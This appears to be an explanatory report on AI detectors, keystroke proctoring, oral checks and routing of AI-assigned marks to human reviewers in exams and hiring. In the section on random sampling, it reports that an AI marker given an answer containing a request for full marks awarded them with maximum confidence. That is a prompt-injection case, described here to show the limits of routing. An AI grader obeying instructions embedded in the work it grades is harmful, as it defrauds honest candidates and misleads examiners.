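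Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had submitted English test scores. Hao cites two studies with large datasets in which carefully developed detectors weren't necessarily biased against non-native speakers. Hao works for ETS, which runs TOEFL and has a stake in detection working. People still cite the old figure as a reason to distrust detectors, as Goldbach (2026), who used to build plagiarism software, did in November in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*.

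An AI detector may flag one group more often than another without being biased. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. It had shown no such gap on essays written before ChatGPT was released, so international applicants probably used AI more.

More polished English can make a false positive less likely with one detector and more likely with another, so it makes little sense to ask whether detectors in general are biased. Park and colleagues compared each manuscript with a version that a professional editor, who was a native speaker, had corrected. Editing reduced the false-positive rate of MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%.

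There is hardly any current evidence on how detectors treat some groups of writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, a much earlier model. Its results are a reason to check how current tools treat autistic writers, but they don't show what that check would find.

A university could run such a check on its own archive of essays from before ChatGPT. If a detector flags none of 600 essays from one group, its true false positive rate for that group is probably no higher than 0.5%. In Jabarian and Imas's test the tools cost an average of 2 to 6 cents per passage, so checking 600 essays would cost perhaps $15 to $35. The university would have to repeat the test after each major update to the detector. Old essays also can't show how students write now, and people who read a lot of AI text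 may start to write like it.

### The time each accusation takes

Investigating the software's flags takes much more staff time than running it. If each flag takes three hours, for rereading the essay, meeting the student, hearing their explanation and writing up a decision, then the roughly 95 flags per 1,000 essays in the first row of the base-rate table would take 284 hours. That is nearly three times the 97 hours per 1,000 scripts saved in the earlier marking example by using AI and reviewing every mark.

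The more accurate tool is worth its price. When 10% of essays involve misuse, staff spend about 14 hours investigating honest students if the false-positive rate is 0.5%, and 103 hours if it is 3.8%. When only 1% of essays involve misuse, staff using the less accurate tool spend almost 16 hours on investigations for every real case it finds.

A detector's score is also weak evidence at a hearing. Goldbach notes that plagiarism software could show a matching sentence and its publication date, which nobody could dispute. A teacher could confirm the match in a minute. An AI detector gives a number and no source, so staff have to look for other evidence, such as the student's drafts.

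Washington State University cancelled its detection contract in February 2026. The university estimated in a memo, summarised in Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), that the software wrongly flagged almost 1,500 of the nearly 150,000 assignments it checked in one term. That estimate assumes a false-positive rate of 1%, which is higher than the best current tools have shown in tests. At 0.1%, the software would have wrongly flagged about 150. But a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence, and a more accurate detector would not by itself have supplied any other.

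Other universities, including Yale, have also turned detection off. This avoids the investigations that flags would have prompted, but teachers can still suspect students and mark them down without saying so. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied used no detector and had no system for penalising AI use. Yet among otherwise similar applicants, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, though differences the researchers couldn't measure may explain part of this. The officers rated essays lower when they thought AI had written them, and they misjudged a third of the human-written ones. Some honest applicants were probably penalised too, without being accused or given a hearing.

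## Supervising tests and recording how work is done

A finished essay contains little evidence of how its author wrote it. To find out, schools, exam bodies and employers can watch people while they work, question them afterwards, or keep a process record, which is a log of how someone did the work, such as successive drafts or the timing of each keystroke.

| Method | Input | Warning sign | Who decides | Likely mistake | Cost to staff and honest candidates |
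|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-down browser | Activity on the computer | An attempt to leave the test window | Software blocks it, staff judge any report | A pop-up looks like an attempt to leave | Technical support; candidates must install software |
| Video proctoring | Camera, sound and screen | A phone, a second person, repeated glances away | Proctor | Innocent movement looks suspicious | Viewing time; a camera in the candidate's home |
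| Keystroke timing | Time and type of each key press | A rhythm typical of copying | Proctor or recruiter | An unusual typist looks like a copyist | Review of each flag; a detailed record of typing |
| Draft history | Saved versions of a document | Large blocks of text that appear at once | Teacher | A student who drafted on paper looks suspicious | Reading time; students must work in one program |
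| Identity check | ID document, face or typing pattern | A mismatch | Proctor | A changed appearance looks like an impostor | A few minutes each; more personal data |
| Oral follow-up | Answers about the work | Inability to explain it | Examiner | Nerves look like ignorance | 10 to 20 minutes of both people's time |
| In-person test | Behaviour in the room | A phone or notes | Invigilator, then exam body | An invigilator misses or misreads something | Rooms and invigilators; travel for candidates |

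A locked-down browser takes the least staff time. *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024) describes how it can stop test-takers from switching tabs, pasting text or minimising the exam window. But it controls only the computer, so remote exams are often recorded on camera as well, and someone then has to review the recording.

### How typing becomes a warning

People take the Duolingo English Test at home with no human watching live. Software analyses the session afterwards for human reviewers, according to the e-Assessment Association's *AI in Test Delivery*. In one task, test-takers have 30 seconds to read a question and five minutes to type an answer. The test disables pasting, and Duolingo also looks for copy-typing, or typing out text from another source instead of composing it.

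*Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes how keystroke records can help distinguish composed answers from copied ones. For each key press, the software measures how long the key stays down and the time since the previous press. It also records the cursor's position and the length of the text so far. It replaces the key with a category (typing, deleting, moving the cursor or something else) and a marker for punctuation, so the model never receives the words. People who compose an answer tend to plan and revise more than people who copy one, which affects their pauses and deletions.

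A neural network turns this sequence into a score. One part detects the rhythm of short runs of keystrokes, and another relates distant parts of the answer to each other.

Duolingo trained and tested the network on 138,000 answers from January to August 2024, including 12,000 from sessions where proctors had confirmed the use of outside material. Given one copied and one honest answer, the network scores the copied one higher 95% of the time. But Duolingo needs a low false-positive rate, and with the threshold set to flag 1% of honest answers, the network catches only 41% of the copied ones. Simpler models that use only totals and averages, such as the number of long pauses, catch 11% to 13%.

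If 200 of 10,000 answers were copied, the network would flag about 83 of them along with 98 honest ones, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

The 41% may not apply to all copying, because the test included only copied answers that proctors had already confirmed with video evidence and another AI check. Some of the answers labeled honest may also have been copied without anyone noticing, which would make the network's false-positive rate look higher than it is.

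Errors also vary by region. The network wrongly flagged 2.8% of clean sessions from Eastern Asia and 1.5% from Southern Asia, but only 0.2% from Northern America. An honest test-taker was about 12 times as likely to be wrongly flagged in Eastern Asia as in Northern America, though unnoticed copying could explain part of this gap. Niu and colleagues call the differences small because the network correctly passed at least 97% of clean sessions in every large region.

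### Why a proctor makes the decision

The network produces a score without an explanation, so a proctor who relied on it alone could not tell the test-taker what they had done wrong. Duolingo therefore sends each flag to a proctor, who looks for other evidence in the recording. *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the company removed "irregular typing patterns" from the evidence that could confirm a flag. The score already reflected typing, so a proctor who cited it would have been counting the same evidence twice. Proctors now look for unusual eye or body movements or an outside resource.

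After this rule change, proctors rejected 71% of planted false flags, up from 50%. The improvement was too large to attribute to chance, though the rounds before and after the change took place months apart and each used a different set of 170 sessions.

The share of the network's real flags that proctors rejected also rose slightly, from 9% to 13%. Belzak and colleagues warn that the new rules may let more cheating through, but they can't tell which of the rejected flags were correct. The rise could also mean that proctors got better at spotting false flags. If 18% of the real flags were false and proctors never rejected a correct one, rejecting half of the false flags would give 9%, and rejecting 71% of them would give 13%. But the figures could also fit if proctors had rejected more correct flags.

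Human review did not protect everyone equally. The table shows how often proctors rejected planted false flags:

| Test-taker's nationality | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian or French | 68% | 87% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |

Each group had only 15 to 30 test-takers per round, so these percentages are imprecise, but the proctors' errors may compound the network's. Suppose 10,000 honest people from each of two regions take the test. At its error rates, the network would flag 279 people from Eastern Asia and 23 from Northern America. If proctors rejected 71% of the first group's flags and 87% of the second's, they would wrongly uphold 81 flags from Eastern Asia and 3 from Northern America. This is only an illustration, since the nationalities don't match the regions exactly, but it shows why an exam body should measure errors for the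 whole process and not just the software.

Employers use similar tools. Codility's *Typing Pattern Detection*, a guide to the company's programming tests for job applicants, describes a flag for code that the applicant seems to have retyped. The software skips solutions of fewer than ten lines and doesn't analyse essays or multiple-choice questions. Codility tells recruiters that flagged code is very likely, but not certain, to have been retyped, and that they should weigh the flag with other evidence. A recruiter with hundreds of applicants may not do so, because rejecting the flagged ones is quicker.

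### Checking who took the test

Typing can also help show whether the right person took the test. In a study of 3,110 people who had taken a test more than once, researchers at the testing organisation ETS found that many features of a person's typing stayed similar from one essay to the next, according to *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024).

Typing patterns alone are still too unreliable to justify disqualifying anyone. *Benchmark Keystroke Biometrics Accuracy From High-Stakes Writing Tasks* reports an equal error rate of 4.7%, meaning that at one threshold the system rejects 4.7% of genuine matches and accepts 4.7% of false ones. At that threshold, if 1,000 honest people retook a test, the system would mistake about 47 of them for someone else.

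Niu and colleagues do better by adding mouse movements. Their system correctly matches 89% of pairs of sessions by the same person and wrongly matches 1% of pairs by different people. Duolingo wants to use it to find people who take the test for several others, which requires comparing each session with many others. If each comparison has an independent 1% chance of a false match, a session compared with 100 others has a 63% chance of at least one. The system is therefore useful for suggesting which recordings a proctor should compare, but not for deciding that two test-takers are the same person.

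### Oral questions and the return to the exam hall

An examiner can also ask students to explain their work. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reports that business schools are doing this partly because deans worry about "cognitive surrender". An oral follow-up tests understanding more directly than it tests authorship, because a student who wrote an essay honestly may explain it badly under pressure, and one who used AI may do well after studying the result.

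If the purpose is to find out what students know, the second outcome is not a serious problem. Dickinson and Marshall (2026), in *An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning*, argue that students who rely on AI are acting rationally in a system that has removed the incentive to learn. Students who expect questions about their work have a reason to understand it, whatever tools they used.

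Questioning every student can take more time than AI saves. In the earlier marking example, AI saved 5.8 minutes per script when an examiner reviewed every mark. A 15-minute conversation with each student would turn that saving into a loss of 9.2 minutes. Questioning one student in five would leave a saving of 2.8 minutes per script. If students don't know in advance who will be questioned, all of them have some reason to prepare.

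Some exam bodies have moved away from remote tests. In December 2025 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, which sets professional accountancy exams, announced that it would end most remote exams from March 2026 because cheating was outpacing its safeguards. The Law School Admission Council announced that most people taking the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, would return to test centres from August 2026, also for security reasons. Both planned exceptions for some candidates.

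In November 2026, England's university regulator, the Office for Students, set out how it expects universities to keep assessments secure and said this would in many cases involve AI-free testing, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026).

In-person supervision can take less staff time than remote proctoring, because one invigilator watches many people at once. An invigilator who supervises 30 candidates for two hours spends four minutes per candidate. A proctor who takes 15 minutes to review a recording of the same exam spends nearly four times as long. However, in-person exams take more of the candidates' time. If each of the 30 candidates travels for an hour, they spend 30 hours travelling in total. Some candidates can't get to a test centre at all.

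Dalrymple (2026) argues in *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure, fair* that several layers of security can make remote exams trustworthy while giving candidates more choice and better access. Dalrymple works for PSI, a company that delivers exams, and so has an interest in keeping remote exams available. The point about access is sound, but an extra layer of security helps only if it catches cheating that the others miss. Two checks that each catch 40% of cheating together catch 64% if their misses are independent, but only 40% if they catch the same people. Each layer also wrongly flags some honest candidates.

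### What employers report

More employers are reporting misconduct by job candidates. In the 2026 survey by the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), 92% had suspected or confirmed misconduct in their selection process, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024. The most common forms were unauthorised AI use in interviews and online assessments (ISE, 2026). The share of employers that reported occasional misconduct rose from 27% to 47% in two years.

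Like the earlier poll of teachers, the survey measures how many respondents have seen a case, not how many candidates cheat. *Early careers recruitment in 2025* (Isherwood, 2025) reports that the 155 employers in the 2025 survey handled over 1.8 million applications, or about 11,600 each. If employers of that size noticed misconduct in just one application in 4,600, 92% of them would have seen at least one case. The question also combines suspected and confirmed cases, so some of the suspected candidates may not have cheated.

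The trend is somewhat more informative than the level, but employers may be checking for misconduct more than they did in 2024. In 2025, 30% of employers told ISE that they had no approach to detecting or addressing it. An employer that starts checking will find more misconduct even if candidates behave as before.

Surveys are better evidence of what employers do than of whether they judge candidates correctly. The share of employers giving candidates guidance on acceptable AI use rose from 55% to 82% in a year. In Greenhouse's survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers, 57% of recruiters said they had added another human interview. Recruiters can report that accurately, but the 34% who said they often screened out legitimate candidates because an application looked fake can't know how many of those candidates were genuine.

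Daniel Chait, chief executive of the hiring software company Greenhouse, told Human Resources Director that more human interviews could not close the gap between the number of applicants and the number who get a conversation. Greenhouse recommends AI interviews instead. Among employers that had added them, 40% said they had found strong candidates they would otherwise have missed. These employers had no comparison group, so the figure reflects their opinion, not a measured effect.

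An extra interview also takes time, and Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) notes that it slows hiring. In the earlier CV example, AI saved 1.9 minutes per application before any review, or about 4.4 hours for a vacancy with 140 applicants. If an employer then gives six shortlisted people an extra 45-minute interview, the interviews take 4.5 hours and cancel the saving. They may still be worthwhile, because the employer would learn more about those six people than from another look at their CVs.

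### What a warning can do

A written warning costs almost nothing and can reduce AI use in online hiring assessments. *What's an effective way to curb genAI use by job candidates?* (Dobson, 2026) describes three versions tested by researchers at the University of Waterloo. The most effective said that the rules prohibited AI and that using it might lead to further review of the answers. Another appealed to fairness, and the third encouraged applicants to answer authentically so that they would get a suitable job. AI use was over 23% in 2025 without a warning and about 10% with one, and applicants did not consider the process less fair.

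The researchers relied on applicants to report their own AI use. Applicants who had just read that AI was forbidden had a good reason to deny using it, so part of the drop may reflect less honest answers rather than less AI use. The researchers also found that applicants mostly used AI for difficult questions or confusing instructions. Clearer instructions might therefore prevent some AI use without any monitoring.

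### How people work when an AI will judge them

Employers that evaluate candidates with AI may also change how candidates work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) asked 208 people in the US to each write captions for 20 pictures in November 2024. They told about half that ChatGPT would judge the captions, and the rest that a graduate student would. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its picture. Both ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded all the captions.

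| | Expected ChatGPT to judge | Expected a person to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Average grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from people, out of 9 | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People who expected an AI judge pasted text almost twice as often, which the researchers treat as a sign of outside help. The instructions did not prohibit pasting, so it wasn't misuse. The finding is less certain than it might seem from the number of captions, because at least 70% of the pasted captions came from 26 people who each pasted text in at least 18 of their 20 captions. The gap therefore depends heavily on how those people happened to be split between the groups.

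The effect on quality is harder to interpret. ChatGPT preferred the captions written for a person, while the human graders slightly preferred those written for ChatGPT. When Almog and colleagues compare captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the human graders give lower grades to those written for ChatGPT. But the choice of judge also affected length, so comparing captions of equal length removes part of the judge's effect on quality.

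Grading with ChatGPT cost $11.67 and took a day of programming, while the graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. More monitoring could use up some of that saving. Based on the pasting rates, if ChatGPT judged all 4,160 captions, about 400 more would be pasted than with human judges. Spending five minutes checking each of those would take 34 hours, well over half the time one human grader needed.

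The experiment also shows how far to trust people's own accounts of their AI use. When asked directly, 13 of the 208 participants admitted using a tool like ChatGPT. When the researchers offered another dollar for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions, 29 said it would. These 29 included only half of the 26 heaviest pasters, along with 13 people who had never pasted anything, so a record of pasting and a question about AI use identify partly different people.

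### Privacy, disability and false flags

Monitoring collects a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong. Duolingo's copy-typing model doesn't use the words people type, which partly addresses the privacy objection, but the test still records the exact keys, the mouse movements and a video. The keystroke log can help identify the typist in another test, so removing the person's name doesn't make the log anonymous.

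Some checks are becoming more intrusive. In 2026 Duolingo introduced a scan for hidden earpieces, in which test-takers hold a phone close to each ear while an app collects sensor data, according to The PIE News' *Duolingo launches new ear scanning technology at DETcon* (2026). Test companies can point out that remote exams are optional, but this is a good defence only if test-takers can reach a test centre with similar prices. Job applicants usually have no such choice.

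Some methods are more likely to cast false suspicion on disabled people. Duolingo's proctors look for unusual body movements and irregular eye movements, which a tic or an eye condition can also cause. Someone who types with one hand or uses dictation software may produce a keystroke record unlike most in the training data. Exam bodies can ask about such conditions beforehand and tell the proctor what to expect, but candidates must then disclose a disability to avoid an accusation. Ending remote exams would not remove the problem, because some disabled people find it easier to take a test at home.

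Human review is the usual answer to the objection about false flags, and Duolingo's figures show that it helps but leaves many errors. *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (2025) reports experiments in which keystroke models were much better than human evaluators at recognising AI-assisted writing. But Kumar, who studies keystroke detection at Bucknell University, cautions that it isn't ready to be the sole basis for deciding misconduct cases, because keyboards and typing habits differ and the research took place in controlled conditions.

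### Logs for disputes or monitoring for everyone

A school can keep draft histories and open one only when someone questions a piece of work. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay. If teachers spend five minutes on every history, they need about 83 hours. If they open only the histories of 30 disputed essays and spend half an hour on each, they need 15 hours and see the working habits of 30 students instead of 1,000.

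A draft history can also shorten disputes. In the earlier text-detection example, investigating the flags took 284 hours, at three hours each. If a draft history reduced each investigation to one hour, the total would fall to about 95. Hearings would also have evidence other than a detector's score. An honest student could show how an argument developed over two weeks, although the history would not show whether the idea came from a chatbot.

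This approach misses misuse that nobody suspects, and teachers may unfairly question the work of some groups more than others. Monitoring everyone avoids relying on teachers' suspicions to choose whom to check, but Duolingo's results show that the software and the proctors can introduce unequal treatment later. Students also need to know from the start that they should keep their drafts. A missing draft history is weak evidence of misuse, because a student may have written on paper or lost a file.

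For coursework, keeping logs for disputes seems the better choice, since the teacher knows the student and can talk to them before deciding. Similarly, an employer can usually ask a candidate about a work sample at the next interview. The case for monitoring everyone is stronger for a remote language test, because the examiner has never met the candidate, a university may rely on the score within days, and a false certificate is hard to withdraw once the student has enrolled. Even there, the exam body could delete cleared candidates' recordings and keystroke logs after the deadline for challenging a result.

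## Choosing which cases to check

A school that opens draft histories only in a dispute looks closely at just a few essays. Employers and exam bodies can check an AI's scores and marks the same way, but they have to choose which cases a person sees. They can pick cases at random or use routing, which sends a person the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong or where an error would do the most harm. They can also run a quick test on every case and investigate those it flags, or wait for candidates to appeal.

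### Ten thousand scripts

Suppose an exam body's AI marks 10,000 scripts and gets 1,000 of the marks wrong. As in the earlier marking example, each script takes 1 minute to run through the AI, 12 to review and 20 to re-mark, and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong marks they see. A routing system picks out a fifth of the scripts, and that fifth contains 70% of the wrong marks.

For each wrong mark that remains, the last three columns add the number of staff hours that the exam body would be willing to spend to prevent it.

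| Design | Staff hours | Wrong marks left | Total if an error costs 1 hour | 3 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 167 | 1,000 | 1,167 | 3,167 | 10,167 |
| Review a random fifth | 607 | 880 | 1,487 | 3,247 | 9,407 |
| Review a routed fifth | 707 | 580 | 1,287 | 2,447 | 6,507 |
| Review everything | 2,367 | 400 | 2,767 | 3,567 | 6,367 |
| Mark everything by hand | 3,333 | 0 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |

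Reviewing the routed fifth takes 100 hours longer than reviewing the random fifth because reviewers find 300 more errors and have to re-mark those scripts. Extending review from the routed fifth to all scripts takes another 1,660 hours and corrects only 180 more marks, which is more than nine hours per extra correction.

AI alone loses the least time overall if a wrong mark is counted as less than about 1.3 hours lost. Routing loses the least from there up to about 4.5 hours, and hand marking does above that. Full review is never the best choice, but only because the table assumes that examiners make no mistakes when they mark by hand. If they got 4% of marks wrong, full review would be best when an error is counted as between about 10 and 40 hours lost.

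In England, Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker would probably rule out the first three rows.

### When a script should go to a person

Reviewing a script is worthwhile if the expected loss it avoids is greater than the cost of the review. Let p be the chance that the AI's mark is wrong and L the cost of a wrong mark in minutes. With the symbols of the net-saving formula, a script should go to a person when

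p·f·L > r + p·f·h

The left side is the loss that the review can expect to prevent. The right side is the time for the review plus the expected time for re-marking. Solving for p gives

p > r / [f·(L − h)]

If a wrong mark uses up three hours, a script is worth reviewing when its chance of a wrong mark is above 12 / (0.6 × 160), or 12.5%. A script picked at random has a 10% chance, so it isn't worth reviewing. In the routed fifth, 700 of 2,000 marks (35%) are wrong, so each of those scripts is worth a 12-minute review. In the other 8,000, fewer than 4% are wrong.

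An error also wastes more time on some scripts than on others. If a wrong mark would waste ten hours because the candidate is close to a pass, the threshold falls to 3.4%. An exam body might therefore review a fairly safe mark near a grade boundary and skip a more doubtful one in the middle of a grade.

In machine learning, selective prediction means that a system accepts some of its decisions and abstains on others, as Kortemeyer (2026) explains in *What a difference two years make*, a study of AI marking at ETH Zurich. In its basic form, cases go to a person based only on how likely the AI is to be wrong. A method called learning to defer also takes account of how well the person would do. If a student's handwriting is illegible, the AI will probably get the mark wrong, but the examiner may too, so the script might not be worth sending.

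Huang and colleagues point out that research on both methods typically treats human accuracy and effort as fixed. But reviewers might read more carefully if they know every script in the pile is doubtful, or they might miss more errors because the scripts are harder. If reviewers caught 40% of the wrong marks in the routed fifth instead of 60%, 720 wrong marks would remain rather than 580.

### How confidence scores decide what a teacher sees

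Routing needs an estimate of p for each script, which usually comes from the AI's confidence in its own mark. Confidence is well calibrated if marks with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The simplest method is to ask the model for a confidence figure. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), this worked better than marking each answer several times and measuring how much the results agreed. However, the stated figures bunched near the top of the scale, so a school that picked a threshold such as 80% without first checking how the figures were spread might send teachers very few scripts.

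Repeated marking can also miss errors that all the runs share. Kortemeyer describes a 2024 system that scored handwritten thermodynamics exams ten times and accepted an exam if the scores varied little. It accepted 212 of 252 exams. But separate software had first turned the handwriting into text, and if it misread an equation, all ten runs could produce the same wrong score.

Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiLLER*, calculate confidence from inside the model. Their system marks short answers for a master's course in data mining. The language model assigns a score ℓ to every possible mark y, and the system turns these scores into probabilities:

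p(y) = exp(ℓ(y)/T) / Σ exp(ℓ(y′)/T)

The sum covers all the possible marks. The most probable mark becomes the AI's mark, and its probability is the confidence. The temperature, T, corrects the model's confidence without changing the mark, and is set using answers that a teacher has already marked. For example, if only two marks are possible and their scores differ by 2, the confidence is 88% when T is 1 and 73% when T is 2.

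An answer goes to the teacher if the confidence is below a threshold, normally 0.50. Raikote and colleagues tried this on 180 answers. The AI made large errors on 12 of them, differing from the teacher by at least two marks.

| Threshold | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them | Exact agreement on the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 (11%) | 8 of 12 | 79% |
| 0.50 | 29 (16%) | 9 of 12 | 82% |
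| 0.60 | 53 (29%) | 11 of 12 | 87% |

The 19 least certain answers contained eight large errors, but the next 34 contained only three, so a teacher who keeps raising the threshold spends more time on each error found. Twelve errors are also too few for a precise result. Finding nine of them is consistent with a true share from about 43% to 95%.

The system sent back 16% of the answers it was tested on, but a teacher using it would have marked 85% of the whole exam. The researchers used 796 of the exam's 976 answers, with the teacher's marks, to train and calibrate the system, and it sent back 29 of the other 180. Routing saves a larger share of the marking in a large exam. If 796 marked answers were also enough for an exam with 10,000, and the system sent back 16% of the rest, the teacher would mark about 23%.

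Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, tested the routing method on three other sets of short answers. The system could mark between 35% and 65% of the answers by itself while agreeing with human marks at a kappa of at least 0.80. The share of marking a school can safely leave to the AI seems to depend heavily on the questions.

### Why routing still needs a random sample

If a person checks only low-confidence marks, nobody finds the errors in the high-confidence ones. Raikote and colleagues deliberately produced such an error by giving a poorly adapted version of their AI marker an answer containing a request for full marks. The marker awarded full marks with maximum confidence, so no confidence threshold would have sent the answer to a teacher. The researchers also found that a temperature fitted to earlier years' exams made the marker overconfident on the new exam.

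An exam body can estimate how many such errors there are by having examiners mark a random sample of the accepted scripts without seeing the AI's marks. If they find no errors in 300 scripts, the true rate is probably below 1%, by the same calculation as for the text detectors (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%).

Those examiners have to catch the errors in the scripts they check. If they only reviewed the AI's marks and caught 60% of the wrong ones, finding no errors in 300 scripts would show only that the error rate was probably below about 1.7%.

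In the 10,000-script example, 300 of the 8,000 accepted marks are wrong. Marking a sample of 300 of these scripts would take 100 hours and reveal about 11 errors. The exam body could then estimate that roughly 150 to 520 of the 8,000 marks are wrong. It would not know where most of the errors are, but it could decide whether to review more scripts to reduce the number.

The random sample also gives an early warning if the AI changes. Someone watching for problems across many cases, like the technician in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, can't rely on routed cases, because those cases are unusual by design. For the same reason, an exam body that retrains its AI only on corrections to routed scripts gives it no examples of its confident mistakes.

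Employers can use the same method on the applications that their software rejects. A recruiter who spends two minutes on each CV can read 300 rejected ones in ten hours. If 15 of those applicants deserved an interview, then so did probably about one in 20 of everyone the software rejected, or around 240 people if it rejected 4,750 of 5,000. The employer should hide the software's scores from the recruiter and mix in some accepted CVs, so that the recruiter can't tell which ones were rejected.

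### A cheap flag before costly evidence

Two-stage checking limits expensive work to a small number of cases. ETS's essay-scoring program, e-rater, has long used this approach. According to *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), e-rater withholds a score if a warning shows that it cannot score the essay, and an essay goes to a second human rater if its scores differ widely. The paper also tests a cheaper first stage, in which a small language model marks every answer and a larger one takes over where the small model's stated confidence is low.

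When checking for misuse, the first stage might be a text detector and the last a formal hearing. In the earlier detection example, the less accurate tool flagged 90 of 100 AI-written essays, along with 34 that students had written themselves. Investigating all 124 at three hours each takes 372 hours. A 15-minute conversation with each flagged student could come first. If it clears 80% of the honest students and, by mistake, 10% of the others, 88 cases remain. The conversations take 31 hours and the investigations 264, for a total of 295.

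The main gain is that only seven honest students face a full investigation instead of 34. The school also loses nine real cases, because a second stage can clear people but can't find anyone the first stage missed. The detector catches 90% of the misuse and the conversation keeps 90% of that, which leaves 81%. A third stage that kept 90% would reduce that to 73%.

### How many checks deter misuse

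Checking an AI's marks can only find errors, but checking candidates can also prevent misuse, because candidates who expect a check may decide to follow the rules.

As with any ban, the expected penalty has to outweigh the gain from cheating. If cheating adds G marks, the school checks a share c of students, each check detects misuse with probability d, and the penalty is P marks, the condition is

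c·d·P > G

If misusing AI adds five marks, a 15-minute oral check detects misuse half the time and the penalty is 60 marks, the school has to check more than 5 / (0.5 × 60), or one student in six, for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. In a class of 200, checking 34 students takes 8.5 hours, compared with 50 hours for the whole class. If the school checks only one student in ten, the expected penalty is three marks, which is less than the five marks gained.

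This condition assumes that honest students are safe. If the oral check also wrongly fails a share u of them, honesty carries an expected cost of c·u·P, and the condition becomes

c·(d − u)·P > G

If one student in five is checked and no one is falsely accused, the expected penalty for cheating is six marks, which is enough to deter a student who would gain five marks by cheating. If the check wrongly fails 15% of honest students, the expected penalty is only 4.2 marks higher for cheating than for honesty, too little to deter that student. False accusations are unjust to the accused students and also weaken the incentive to be honest.

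The same penalty also affects people differently. A student who loses an assignment's marks may lose a scholarship or may only end up with a lower average. If the penalty is a zero, a student who expects 15 marks for honest work can lose only those 15, so the rule deters weak students least, though they may gain the most from AI. Employers have even less to threaten with, because an applicant who would be rejected without AI loses little by being rejected for using it.

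Students also learn how the school chooses whom to check. If only essays with a high detector score lead to an oral check, students can run a detector themselves and edit until the score drops. Their chance of being checked is then close to zero, whatever the overall rate of checks. A school can prevent this by choosing some students at random and announcing what share will be checked, but not who. The announcement matters because students respond to the risk they believe they face, and checks they don't know about won't deter them.

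### Texas's state tests

Texas uses both routing and random checks on millions of answers. An automated engine has scored written answers in the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) since December 2023. It learns to predict human scores from thousands of answers already scored by people, and is not a chatbot. People review about a quarter of its scores, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026).

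The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on 9.7 million answers in reading and language arts, explains how answers reach a person:

| Reason | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Unusual wording or scores | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| Total | 27.8% | 29.2% |

The human score is final, and the human scorer doesn't see the engine's score. This prevents anchoring, but each of these answers takes as long to score as it would without the engine. The agency uses the random sample to monitor the engine every day and to retrain it on the current year's answers.

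For short answers, the engine matched the human score 87.1% of the time in the random sample and 72.5% in the low-confidence group. Two people scoring the same answer also agreed less often in the low-confidence group (78.9%) than in the random sample (84.8%). Answers that are hard for the engine therefore tend to be hard for people too, and learning-to-defer methods are designed to account for this.

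These figures also give a rough idea of how well the routing works. The low-confidence answers made up less than a fifth of the total but contained a little over a third of the disagreements between the engine and people. That is about twice as many disagreements as a random selection of the same size would contain, but the routing was much less effective than in the 10,000-script example. The engine still differed from a person on roughly one in ten of the answers it scored with higher confidence. Many of these differences are probably matters of judgement, given how often two people disagree.

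Sending some answers to people achieved very little. About 65,000 answers went to experts because they contained too many words outside the engine's vocabulary, and the experts gave nearly all of them zero. The agency is considering whether to stop sending such answers to people. By contrast, about 10% of essays received an automatic zero, mostly because they had fewer than nine words or copied the passage. These essays are also left out of the random sample, so checking the sample cannot reveal a fault in the rules that produce the zeros.

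The agency told Menchaca that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* (2026) puts the net saving from 2023 to 2024 at about $9.8 million and reports that the agency hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers, down from about 15,000. But The Texas Tribune (2024) reported a fall from about 6,000 scorers to fewer than 2,000. Both accounts imply a cut of about two-thirds.

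### What appeals reveal

Texas school districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. Menchaca reports 2,758 such requests about reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. The 2026 requests led to more than 13,300 raised scores, about twice as many as the year before. Because requests had tripled, the success rate fell from roughly 31% to about 21%, assuming each request concerned one score.

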